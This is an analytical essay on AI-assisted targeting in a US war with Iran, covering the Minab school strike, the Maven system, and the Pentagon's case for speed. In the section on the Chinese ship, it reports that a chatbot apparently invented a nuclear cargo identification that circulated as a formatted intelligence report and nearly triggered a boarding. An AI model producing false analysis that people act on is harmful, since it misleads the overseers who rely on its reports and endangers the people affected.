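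The New York Times published the inquiry's preliminary findings on 11 March, citing US officials and others familiar with them. According to these people, the Defense Intelligence Agency gave Central Command "target coding" that still labelled the school building as a military target. Officers at Central Command then used the old data to create the strike coordinates. Ali and Stewart reported much the same thing that day, citing two sources. The White House replied that the investigation was still going on.

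This explained the error in the file but not how it passed the checks. When the agency's data are old, intelligence officers should update them with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and Central Command must check what other agencies send it. In March, investigators did not yet know who had failed to update or check the data, or whether the Defense Intelligence Agency had newer information elsewhere. Officials told the newspaper that Iran's navy had been a low priority for the agency, which was more concerned with Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. They had also asked whether AI was to blame and, at that stage, thought it unlikely.

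The New York Times compared the case to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because it used old maps. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because CIA staff had too many tasks.

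In June, The Wall Street Journal reported that an intelligence analyst had left a note about the Minab site years before the war and nobody had acted on it. Citing public reporting, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote in a July letter to Hegseth that as early as 2019 the analyst had questioned the description of the building as part of a military base. According to the news site Harici, the analyst had recorded the changes in a separate digital tool that wasn't connected to the official targeting database, so the information never reached commanders.

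If that is correct, the military already had the information it needed to avoid the strike, because a colleague of the planners had noticed a problem with the entry about seven years earlier. But all of this comes from unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not released the note, so its exact wording is unknown. It may have stated clearly that the building was a school or expressed a more general doubt about the entry.

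### The database warnings and the missing review

On 7 July CNN reported that senior commanders had approved strikes in Iran, including the one that hit the school, after bypassing warnings in the databases they used that information about potential targets was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* attributes this to three CNN sources and says the warnings to verify old intelligence were repeated. Two of the sources said the commanders bypassed them for "expediency", because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war.

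Harici describes two databases. The older one, MIDB, still held the official targeting data. Its planned replacement, an AI-backed platform called MARS, was years behind schedule. Both indicated that users should update the information before relying on it.

In March it seemed possible that nobody had realised the data were old, but according to CNN's sources, commanders knew and accepted the risk. Knowing that the data were old is still different from knowing that a particular building was a school. A warning that data are old is a reason to check the target again, but if hundreds of targets carry the same warning, officers in a hurry might stop paying attention to it. The analyst's note was about this one site, but commanders apparently never saw it.

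CNN also reported in July that the military had never ordered the third stage of the damage assessment. In that stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. The three sources told Cohen that this stage almost always follows a noteworthy strike immediately, and that its absence was unprecedented. They also said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with the people involved, so only a handful of officers could read them. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not use the interviews to avoid the same mistake.

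Officials disagree about the reason. One source told Cohen that "the Pentagon was in damage control" and that leaders did not want another third-stage assessment like the one from a year earlier. That assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. It angered the White House and Hegseth, and General Jeffrey Kruse, the agency's director, later lost his job. A separate US official told CNN that the case clearly needed an independent investigation, that this was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not happen at once.

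The first source disputed this and said both could have gone ahead together. The dispute is hard to settle from outside, but the two sides agree that the third stage had not taken place more than four months after the strike. The defence of the delay would be more convincing if the independent investigation had produced a public result.

### The status of the inquiry

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command and has not released the general's name. Three officials told Reuters that it was a "15-6", an administrative inquiry under Army rules that can lead to disciplinary action. An official told NPR in March that it would take months and include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike.

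The general submitted a first version to Central Command in April, according to members of Congress and a US official. It has stayed there since, so the headquarters that ordered the strike has also been in charge of the report about it. The US official told Cohen that the inquiry needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the investigation as in its final stages.

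Trump's position changed again over the summer. In June he said of the strike that "mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused the strike, but he doubted that there could ever be a conclusive report. He suggested that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated" but offered no evidence.

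More of the findings leaked in September. Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the review described the strike as a "cascade of preventable failures". They said Trump had pressed for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which shortened the time for compiling targets. They also cited gaps in the information about the site, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and an overreliance on technology, including AI. Some retellings simplified this considerably. The headline of *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, mentions only AI, although the article also lists the other causes. Also in September, a UN fact-finding mission accused the United States of a probable war crime, and the State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

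On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) and Crust News relayed the story. According to Crust News' summary, the report had been almost finished for months and attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI.

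The elections passed without the release of the inquiry's findings. O'Connor wrote in late November that they were still unpublished, and there was no sign of them by early December. The leaks are consistent about the old data, which several separate groups of sources support, but much less specific about who did what. The public does not know which officers were supposed to verify the target, who approved it, who bypassed the warnings or whether the inquiry recommends disciplining anyone.

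### The Chinese ship

CNN reported on 18 September that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters for US special operations forces in the Pacific, had asked an AI chatbot to analyse the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) dates this to the spring, when US forces were fighting Iran.

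The fullest summary is by Brittiney V (2026), in *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification*, a newsletter that openly campaigns against AI targeting. According to it, the chatbot combined public shipping data with secret signals intelligence (information from intercepted communications) and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Officers normally assume that a document in that format has been reviewed. The report circulated within the military, and US forces began preparing to intercept the ship.

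Two of CNN's sources said armed service members were getting ready to board the ship. One of them and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. Someone then checked the basis for the report and found that the cargo identification was false, and officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to start. One source called the assessment "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

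That last phrase is one person's opinion. Boarding a Chinese ship by mistake would have caused a serious dispute with China, but it's impossible to say how China would have responded. According to the newsletter's headline, the United States "almost struck" the ship, but the article itself describes a boarding operation. Although there was no plan to destroy the ship, the case belongs with targeting errors because forces prepared to act on a false belief about its cargo.

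The evidence for the near-boarding is much thinner than for Minab. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the account to four anonymous sources, and Brittiney V mentions a fifth for the aircraft. Articles in the shipping press, including Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, repeat CNN's reporting and add no independent confirmation. The Pentagon and the special operations command did not comment.

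Nobody has published the ship's name, flag, owner or real cargo. Without the name, outsiders can't compare the story with ship-tracking data and port records the way they compared the Minab story with satellite images, so they have to decide how far to trust CNN and its sources. Several people gave CNN similar details, which makes the basic story believable, but they may all have learned it from the same internal account.

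The chatbot is also unidentified, and could have been a commercial product or one built for the government. If the analyst used an approved tool on a classified network, the error happened inside the system that the Pentagon is now expanding. Putting secret intelligence into an ordinary public chatbot would have been a security breach as well as an analytical mistake.

The summaries also differ on who got the cargo wrong. The Straits Times says the analyst misidentified it, while Raw Story attributes the error to a chatbot's bad guess. Without the analyst's question and the chatbot's answer, it is impossible to tell whether the software invented the nuclear components or the analyst read too much into a more cautious reply. It is also unclear whether the original signals intelligence had given the military any reason to suspect the ship.

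## Whether AI caused the errors

An AI chatbot probably produced the false claim about the Chinese ship's cargo. AI's role in the Minab strike is harder to judge, because the mistake about the school predates the software. The building belonged to the base before Project Maven began, and the target data was never updated, so the strike could have happened without an AI system inventing anything. AI may still have made the mistake less likely to be caught, and officials involved in the Pentagon's review have reportedly said so. The Pentagon has not confirmed that AI played a role in either case.

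### Four ways AI can contribute

Software can contribute to a targeting error by mislabeling a building, such as identifying a school as a barracks. This is what people usually imagine when they ask whether AI was to blame. Software can also contribute without generating false information, and showing that requires different evidence.

| Contribution | What happens | What would confirm it | What would rule it out |
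|---|---|---|---|
| False output | The program states something false that its sources did not contain | The sources and the program's answer, with the falsehood only in the answer | The same falsehood in an older source |
| Unflagged error | The program passes on false data with no sign that the data are doubtful | A screen or report that showed the entry without its age or any warning | Proof that the user saw a clear warning |
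| Pace | The program speeds up the work until people shorten or skip checks | Too little time per file for the required checks, at a rate staff could not have reached without the program | Full checks on this file, or the same rate in campaigns without AI |
| Reduced checking | People check less because they trust the program | Reviewers who accepted its suggestions but looked harder at those from colleagues | Equal scrutiny of both |

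Pace and reduced checking are easy to confuse because in both cases nobody examines the file properly. An officer with two minutes per file can't check it, even if they distrust the software. Another officer may have two hours but not check because the software has always been right so far. More time would help the first officer but might not help the second.

### The ship

Lillis and Cohen broke the story of the ship for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). WAAV's *AI Error Nearly Led U.S. Military to Intercept Chinese Ship* (2026), a radio station's summary of their article, says the chatbot wrongly identified material listed in the cargo manifest, which would be a false output. The manifest existed before the chatbot analysed it, and officials who reviewed the intelligence found the error before anyone boarded the ship.

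The chatbot also had secret intercepts to work with. If one of them already described the cargo as nuclear components, the chatbot only repeated someone else's mistake. The Straits Times instead blames the analyst for the misidentification. False output is still the most likely explanation, because the published accounts don't mention any suspicion about the cargo before the analyst turned to the chatbot.

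Reduced checking may have helped the error spread. Any doubts in the chatbot's first answer could have disappeared when the analyst used AI again to format it as a standard intelligence report. But the officers who began preparing the operation may not have known that AI was involved. In that case, they would have trusted the report because it had a familiar format and came from a colleague, not because they trusted AI. Nothing published suggests that a lack of time played a part.

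### The competing readings of Minab

People suspected AI within days of the school strike. On Science Friday, a US radio programme, one speaker mentioned speculation that Claude had mistaken a civilian target for a military one. The journalist Karen Hao replied that AI's role was unclear and that US officials thought it unlikely. On 11 March, Harding's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) reported that experts were asking whether AI was too inaccurate and inexperienced for targeting in a major war. Prospect wrote only that AI "may be to blame" in the headline of *His mother waved him off to school. He didn’t return* (2026).

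Some test results supported the critics. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, so they predate the version of the software used against Iran. They also measure how well the software recognises objects in images, whereas the building at Minab already had a label.

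Albergotti (2026) takes the opposite view in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by the news site Semafor on 18 March. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades. Human analysts had missed the changes in satellite images, and had either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Even Iranian business listings included the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can.

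Albergotti's sources mostly explained how targeting normally works, and much of the account describes what "would have" happened. According to them, people review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can request that a computer-vision program compare old and new images pixel by pixel. The program that is best at detecting changes therefore runs only after a person has noticed one. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone requested such a comparison for Minab. The capability was probably available, since *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists computer-vision detection among Maven's basic functions.

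Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, also doubted that AI had malfunctioned. He told Livingstone that the strike was "almost definitely" on given coordinates, although he had no inside knowledge of it. He is probably right, but AI may still have supplied the coordinates. The Washington Post reported that Maven was issuing precise coordinates during the planning. Matviyuk also thought the main problem was how close the school was to a military site. That fits the evidence less well, because the school was itself on the target list and was not hit by a missile meant for the military site.

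Palantir supplies the software but does not maintain the Defense Intelligence Agency's database, so it could reasonably argue that the military is responsible for old entries. That argument would apply to the false label, but it would not explain how Maven should treat a label that nobody has checked for years. Palantir declined to comment to The Washington Post.

### What later reports add

Semafor's article came out before the most important leaks. In the autumn, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If that is correct, the software was involved in choosing this target, not just in the wider campaign. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human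 made the final decision. He may well be right, but that person could have approved a recommendation that should never have reached them.

"Recommended" could mean that Maven found the building in new imagery and judged it to be military, or that it moved an existing entry up the list. The second is much more likely. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from the German technology news site heise, reports that Maven is said to have adopted the wrong classification from a US database. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. The walls between the school and the base were up by 2016, a year before Project Maven began and about eight years before Claude became part of it.

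A person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the building had been identified as a factory, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says the US had classified it as a naval facility. The Post's source may have been speaking loosely or confused the building with another. But if the final target file really said "factory", a person or a program must have changed the description at some point, and a false output would be possible after all.

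It is uncertain whether Maven passed on the old label without a warning. According to Common Dreams, CNN's sources said in July that senior officials had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. So the commanders had a general warning about old data. Maven may have repeated this warning beside the entry for the school, or it may have shown only a description, coordinates and a rank. The more specific warning, an analyst's note from 2019, was in a tool with no link to the official database, so Maven probably couldn't display it.

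There is better evidence that the pace of targeting contributed to the errors. CNN reported that commanders bypassed the warnings to save time, and The New Arab reported that analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. A person familiar with the targeting process told The Washington Post that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed Central Command's intelligence analysts. Bloomberg's sources, however, attributed the rush to pressure from Trump. Maven would have contributed by making it possible to prepare so many targets in that time.

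The main evidence for reduced checking is the statement by officials involved in the review that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike. It deserves more weight than the early speculation because it comes from inside the inquiry, but the published versions give almost no detail. Erfan describes the overreliance as relying on an AI system for work that used to take human analysts hours. This could mean that officers trusted Maven too much, or only that they had too few people to do the work another way. Livingstone, citing Politico, reports that in February Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre by about 90 percent and Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one. With so few people left, some checks might have disappeared regardless of how much officers trusted the software.

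According to The Decoder, which cites The New York Times, the satellite imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the school already had its own entrances, a wall and a sports field, so the imagery was probably good enough to show that something was wrong. If so, the main failure was that nobody looked at it carefully, which suggests that a fast pace or reduced checking was more to blame than a lack of information.

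The statements from March and September can both be true. The officials who told The New York Times in March that AI was probably not to blame had been asking whether a model or another data program had caused the mistaken targeting. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September were describing how people had relied on the technology. That reliance could have contributed to the errors even if the technology itself did not cause them.

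### Would the school have been hit anyway?

Even without Maven, Central Command might well have struck the school at some point in the war, because the same outdated file would still have listed it as a military target. US forces had destroyed the wrong building because of bad data before, without AI, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

The strike might not have come on the first morning, however. At the pace of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces would have hit fewer than half of the roughly 1,000 targets they hit in the first 24 hours. A delay could have saved the children, because the staff were already phoning parents to collect them. A missile that evening would still have destroyed the building, but it would probably have been almost empty.

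This argument depends on where Minab came in the order of targets. The missiles struck less than two hours into the campaign, which suggests that planners had placed the base early, so a shorter list might have included it too. The argument also assumes that the military needed Maven to reach 1,000 targets, and Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress much the same. If he was right, the Pentagon can't easily credit the software with the pace and also treat it as irrelevant to mistakes made in the rush.

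If the military had kept Maven but taken another few weeks, officials could have used the time to check the targeting intelligence. They had already received messages about old intelligence, and a recent image of the block would have shown a school. The extra time would probably have had a better chance of preventing the strike than removing Maven, because officials could have corrected the false entry.

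Even so, more time would not necessarily have prevented the error. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times over the years, in peacetime, without updating the database, and Kaine complained in his letter that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". A slower campaign would have helped only if someone had used the extra weeks to look at new evidence instead of just reconfirming the old entry. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started a separate, optional procedure for vetting the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip that step on the first day of a campaign.

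These comparisons show why bad data and AI could both have contributed to the errors. The old data explain why the file described a school as a military site, but not why nobody corrected the file in the days before the launch. The speed of the work and trust in the software could have contributed to that failure. An essay reposted by Palestina Komitee, a Dutch pro-Palestinian group, blames both the people who left the database out of date and the people whose fast system turned that lapse into deaths. The children might have lived if either group had acted differently.

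Some people argue that more AI would have prevented the strike. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that a program could automatically compare the target list with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. It seems plausible that this would have worked for Minab, where the school had a website. But the military apparently did not run such a check, and the argument for one doesn't show that the software it did use was harmless.

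### The records that would decide it

The Pentagon could settle most of this with records it probably has:

- The history of the target entry, including who or what nominated the building, when, and every description it has had. This would show whether Maven added anything false and where the word "factory" came from.
- A copy of what Maven displayed for the site, with any warning about the age of the data, and a record of whether anyone had to acknowledge the warning before going on.
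- The time each reviewer spent on the file and which images they opened.
- Any request for the optional vetting or for a computer-vision comparison, and the reason if somebody refused it.
- Any questions that staff put to Claude about the site, with its answers.

Investigators could not tell from one school's file whether officers were rushed or trusted the software too much. They would also need to compare it with other old entries on the same list. If officers spent just as little time on targets that people had nominated, the pace of work is the better explanation. If officers checked those targets carefully but approved Maven's suggestions at a glance, they were trusting the software too much.

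Nobody outside the military seems able to provide this information. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. One source told Cohen that the missing third stage of the military's damage assessment could have served as evidence, although it would not have determined who was at fault.

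Congress has asked for only some of the information needed to tell whether AI caused the errors. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a human had verified the target. In July, Kaine sent a letter with seven questions about analysts' concerns, the target list and the unpublished report, but none about software. For the ship, investigators would need much less: the manifest, the intercepts, the analyst's question and the chatbot's answer.

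## The military case for expanding AI

The Pentagon settled on its main argument for AI before the war with Iran. In January 2026 Hegseth told an industry audience at SpaceX that "speed wins", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, and he used the phrase again in his strategy memo that month. He wrote that military AI will be "a race for the foreseeable future", so the Pentagon must treat adoption rates as "decisive variables", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes another line, in which he accepted that speed carried risks but argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment is the degree to which a system does what people intend.

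Other officials have given their reasons. Emil Michael, the chief technology officer, told the House hearing in the spring, according to Rev, that without "technological overmatch" American service members "will pay the price in combat". Stanley said at the same hearing that combining human judgement with AI gives "better decisions faster" and so reduces unintended harm to civilians and their property. Cooper said in March that the tools let commanders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", as Klare reports.

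Put together, these statements amount to an argument with five claims:

1. Rivals, above all China, will use AI in war whatever the United States does.
2. The side that decides faster wins battles.
3. AI makes targeting faster without making it less accurate.
4. The known errors came from people and data, and the Pentagon can fix them.
5. Slowing down would cost more lives than it saved.

Officials have not published the argument in this form. The claim about errors comes mainly from unnamed officials who blamed the Minab strike on old data. The case for expansion depends on this claim, because if it is wrong, more AI could lead to more strikes like that one.

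### The race with China

Stanley told Congress that China had invested "upwards of $300 billion" in energy and computing for its own AI. That figure covers national infrastructure, not military systems, and by his own account American industry spent more in 2025 alone. Michael said that adversaries "can never replicate" the American innovation ecosystem and that this advantage "makes the outcome inevitable". If he is right, the United States could do some extra testing and still win.

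Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, makes a better case in *Sensing the Threat*. She accepts that the United States has the better technology but argues that it could still lose because its analysts search most satellite images by hand. She imagines Chinese forces tracking troop movements and construction across a whole region in near-real time while American commanders wait for one reviewer after another. She considers computer vision already mature and says secrecy rules, professional habits and slow procurement are holding it back. Her information dates from early January, before US forces used Maven on a large scale in Iran.

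There is much less public evidence about what China can do. *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), mentions Chinese experiments with AI decision-support systems. When Katrina Manson asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI warfare, the official replied that it is very difficult to know what is in an enemy's mind. Kraus (2026) recounts the exchange in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on Project Maven. This uncertainty probably helps the Pentagon's case, since no military would wait for proof that a rival had a working system before building its own.

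Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch rejects the idea that the United States must build these systems because others will. She told Common Dreams that other states had created treaties against landmines and cluster munitions despite objections from major military powers, and that those powers eventually came to respect the new norms. The comparison is limited because the United States, China and Russia have not joined either treaty. Inspectors can also find a landmine, but they may struggle to tell software that ranks targets from software that orders spare parts. Maven now does both, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

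The United States can also speed up the race. One speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion said the strikes on Iran had shown other militaries how useful such systems are. If so, some of the rival programmes that officials will cite in next year's budget may be responses to Operation Epic Fury.

Kane and Chaudhry support wider adoption and argue that military competition depends on how broadly a force can integrate a technology, not on who fields the most advanced version first. Broad integration requires training, testing and legal staff, which the Pentagon has not expanded to match its list of suppliers. China's plans are a good reason to have AI for targeting, but the Pentagon still needs to recheck old intelligence, such as a ten-year-old file on a building in Iran.

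### Deciding faster than the enemy

The military theory behind the Pentagon's emphasis on speed comes from John Boyd, an Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A force that completes the loop sooner leaves its enemy reacting to a situation that has already changed. Even ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for urgent policy attention to autonomous weapons, accepts that AI shortens this loop in ways that "materially affect tactical outcomes".

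The best evidence comes from Ukraine. In 2022 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment unit, began using Maven to find Russian equipment and passing the locations to Ukrainian forces. Kraus reports that the corps shared 70 targets on some days and 267 on the busiest. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that sometimes only seconds passed between the Americans finding something and the Ukrainians acting on it. The software performed poorly at first because nobody had adapted it to snow or tanks, but engineers retrained it overnight.

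A rocket launcher can drive away minutes after firing, so slow targeting may be useless. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, wants AI for a different reason. He told Task & Purpose that his staff had too few analysts and often left a lot of information "on the floor".

But a building can't escape during an extra day of checking, and the school at Minab had stood in the same place for years. Military planners could reply that surprise works only once, so they need to hit as much as possible in the first hours of a war. This is a fair point about air defences and command posts, but it is also a reason to check fixed targets before the war, when planners don't have to act faster than the enemy can react.

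Speeding up one step may also achieve little if the next one is slow. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that US forces need 72 hours of lead time to plan and coordinate a day's air missions, and that artillery units with faster targeting will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. They argue that acceleration "rarely yields significant operational improvement" unless the military also changes who makes decisions, who validates the information and who supervises the software.

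Something like this may have happened in Iran. According to Manson, cited in GZERO Media (2026), adding language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. US forces hit about 1,000 on the first day, a fifth of that capacity, and averaged about 340 a day over the first 38 days, or 7 percent. The figures are not strictly comparable, because processing a target in software takes much less work than striking it, but they suggest that the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets limited the campaign more than the software did. If so, staff could have spent some of the time Maven saved on checking old files, with little effect on the number of strikes.

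### Whether pace brought victory

Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official who thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory, doesn't deny that Maven worked. He told O'Connor that a focus on the number of targets had come at the expense of strategy. Jon Bateman, who worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when Project Maven was new, made a similar point in an interview with Manson, saying the Pentagon had been seduced by numbers before, when it used body counts to measure progress in earlier wars.

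The course of the war supports Feldstein. Strikes on the first day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. In July Cooper reportedly warned that the target list was mostly exhausted, which O'Connor compares to remarks by General Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld during the war in Afghanistan. But in late November Khamenei's son led the country, Iranian forces were still attacking Americans in the region, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to the Republicans' defeats in the midterm elections.

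Cooper's assessment is much more favourable. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving Air Force officer, cites his statement that US forces achieved their military objectives in less than forty days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region and American interests. Cooper was not replying to Feldstein, but his statement is the closest thing to an official answer.

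Both men could be right, because "degrade" is a modest goal. A navy that has lost most of its ships is weaker, even if the rest can still deter tankers. But if Iran can keep the strait effectively closed nine months into the war, it remains able to threaten the region by any ordinary standard. Cooper's claim makes the later strikes harder to explain, since he was running out of targets months after he says US forces had achieved their objectives.

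*The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) argues that strategic air power "failed yet again" in Iran, even with AI's help. Bombing has often failed to make governments give in, so Maven may only have helped the United States reach the same result sooner. If so, it would be unfair to blame Maven for the outcome, but officials also could not cite the number of strikes as proof of its value.

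The Iran war weakens the assumption that hitting targets faster ends a war sooner. Once planners have struck the most important sites, they move on to less valuable ones, where a mistake can kill just as many civilians for a smaller military gain. The Pentagon may have learned part of this lesson. Defense One reported in September that the war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations over 90 days. Still, one war can't show that speed is worthless, and nobody knows how this one would have gone at half the pace. In Ukraine, quick targeting helped an invaded country defend itself.

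### Speed and accuracy

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised the whole targeting process, starting with simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets. In the best-known result, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

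Even if the comparison overstates the software's advantage, saving that much labour is impressive. But Probasco studied how the Army and its contractors built Maven, not how often it was wrong, and she reports no error rates for the 20 people or the 2,000. Her team attended one exercise and, between June 2023 and February 2024, interviewed people involved in the project. Commanders had judged the project by targeting efficiency. Practice targets are a poor test of whether staff would notice that a listed naval building had become a school.

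Army leaders also hoped that Maven would let units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to reject a target. Vision of Humanity treats this as the rate engineers designed the system for and asks whether Maven could recognise outdated intelligence at that speed. Probasco presents the rate only as a goal. Each member of a team of 20 would have to make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds, if only one person looked at each target. That might be enough time to confirm a tank in an open field, but probably not to find out what has happened to a building over the last ten years.

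Public tests of Maven's image recognition are mostly old, and their results conflict. A week after combat trials began in December 2017, the first algorithm was about 80 percent accurate at identifying people, vehicles and types of building in drone video, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Manson's book describes worse performance in the same period. Kraus writes that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and that its early detections were wrong more than half the time.

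The 2024 figures, about 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts, are also out of date. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that the training images showed mainly deserts and that the success rate dropped elsewhere. Success rates like these also combine different kinds of mistakes. If the program misses a tank, the military loses an opportunity, but if it labels a bus as a tank, people may die. A program that misses many targets but raises few false alarms could be safer than one with a higher overall score.

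Newer evidence is limited. Manson says that in the summer of 2025 developers showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that their algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. The effort then partly stalled because the software arrived late and was difficult to put on different drones. She was also told that the military would accept more errors in a war at sea, where civilian ships would have had time to leave. This tolerance for errors limits how far the China argument can justify the use of AI in Iran, because a program accurate enough for a stretch of ocean cleared of civilian ships may not be accurate enough for a town.

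Officials have said more about how much people used Maven in Iran than about how well it performed. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that users went through 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). There seems to be no published accuracy test for the version used in the war.

For language models, Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test on which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The test dates from April 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models available now, and its questions were not about targeting. Even a test on targeting files might not be enough. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) objects that existing evaluations provide little evidence of how people work with AI under time pressure and inside a chain of command.

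Stanley answered the accuracy question most directly when Representative Sara Jacobs pressed him about civilian harm. He first said this was not the responsibility of the Pentagon's research and engineering office and deferred to colleagues in policy. When she asked again, he said his team considered the risk every day. "AI by itself makes mistakes, humans by themselves make mistakes," he told her, so the aim is to combine them. That is plausible, because a tired analyst and an image-recognition program probably overlook different things, but he gave no figures to support it.

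The Pentagon may not have the records to compare error rates with and without AI, which requires knowing which strikes used it. When asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether its forces had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. The claim that AI adds speed without reducing accuracy could still be true, but the public evidence supports only the part about speed.

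### When a lower error rate still means more errors

Even if AI makes each strike more accurate, the total number of mistakes may increase if the number of strikes also rises. In a hypothetical case where strikes rise tenfold and the error rate halves, there are five times as many mistakes.

| Case | Strikes | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, a short target list | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
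| With AI, a list ten times as long | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Without AI, the same long list over more time | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |

If "without losing accuracy" refers to each strike, the claim is true, because the error rate has fallen. If it means that civilians are in no greater danger, its truth depends on how many targets the military would have struck without AI. If the military would have stopped at 1,000 strikes, using AI has led to 80 more mistakes. If it would have struck all 10,000 targets anyway, only more slowly, AI has prevented 100 mistakes.

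Iran was probably a mixture of the two. Planners might eventually have reached the targets on the old lists without AI, but Maven also suggested others. Kraus notes that more efficient targeting could lead decision-makers to order more strikes, including in places where they risk killing civilians. On the first day, US forces hit targets at more than twice the pace of the 2003 invasion, so the error rate would have had to fall by more than half to keep the day's mistakes from rising. No public figures exist for the error rate in either campaign.

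Shortening a war could save more civilians than the extra errors kill. Suppose each error kills five civilians, so that the 80 additional errors kill 400. If the war also kills 200 civilians a month in other ways, such as hunger, disease and enemy fire, then ending it more than two months earlier would save more people than the errors kill. This is the best answer to the multiplication argument, but it needs evidence that the extra strikes shorten the war, and there is none so far from the Iran war.

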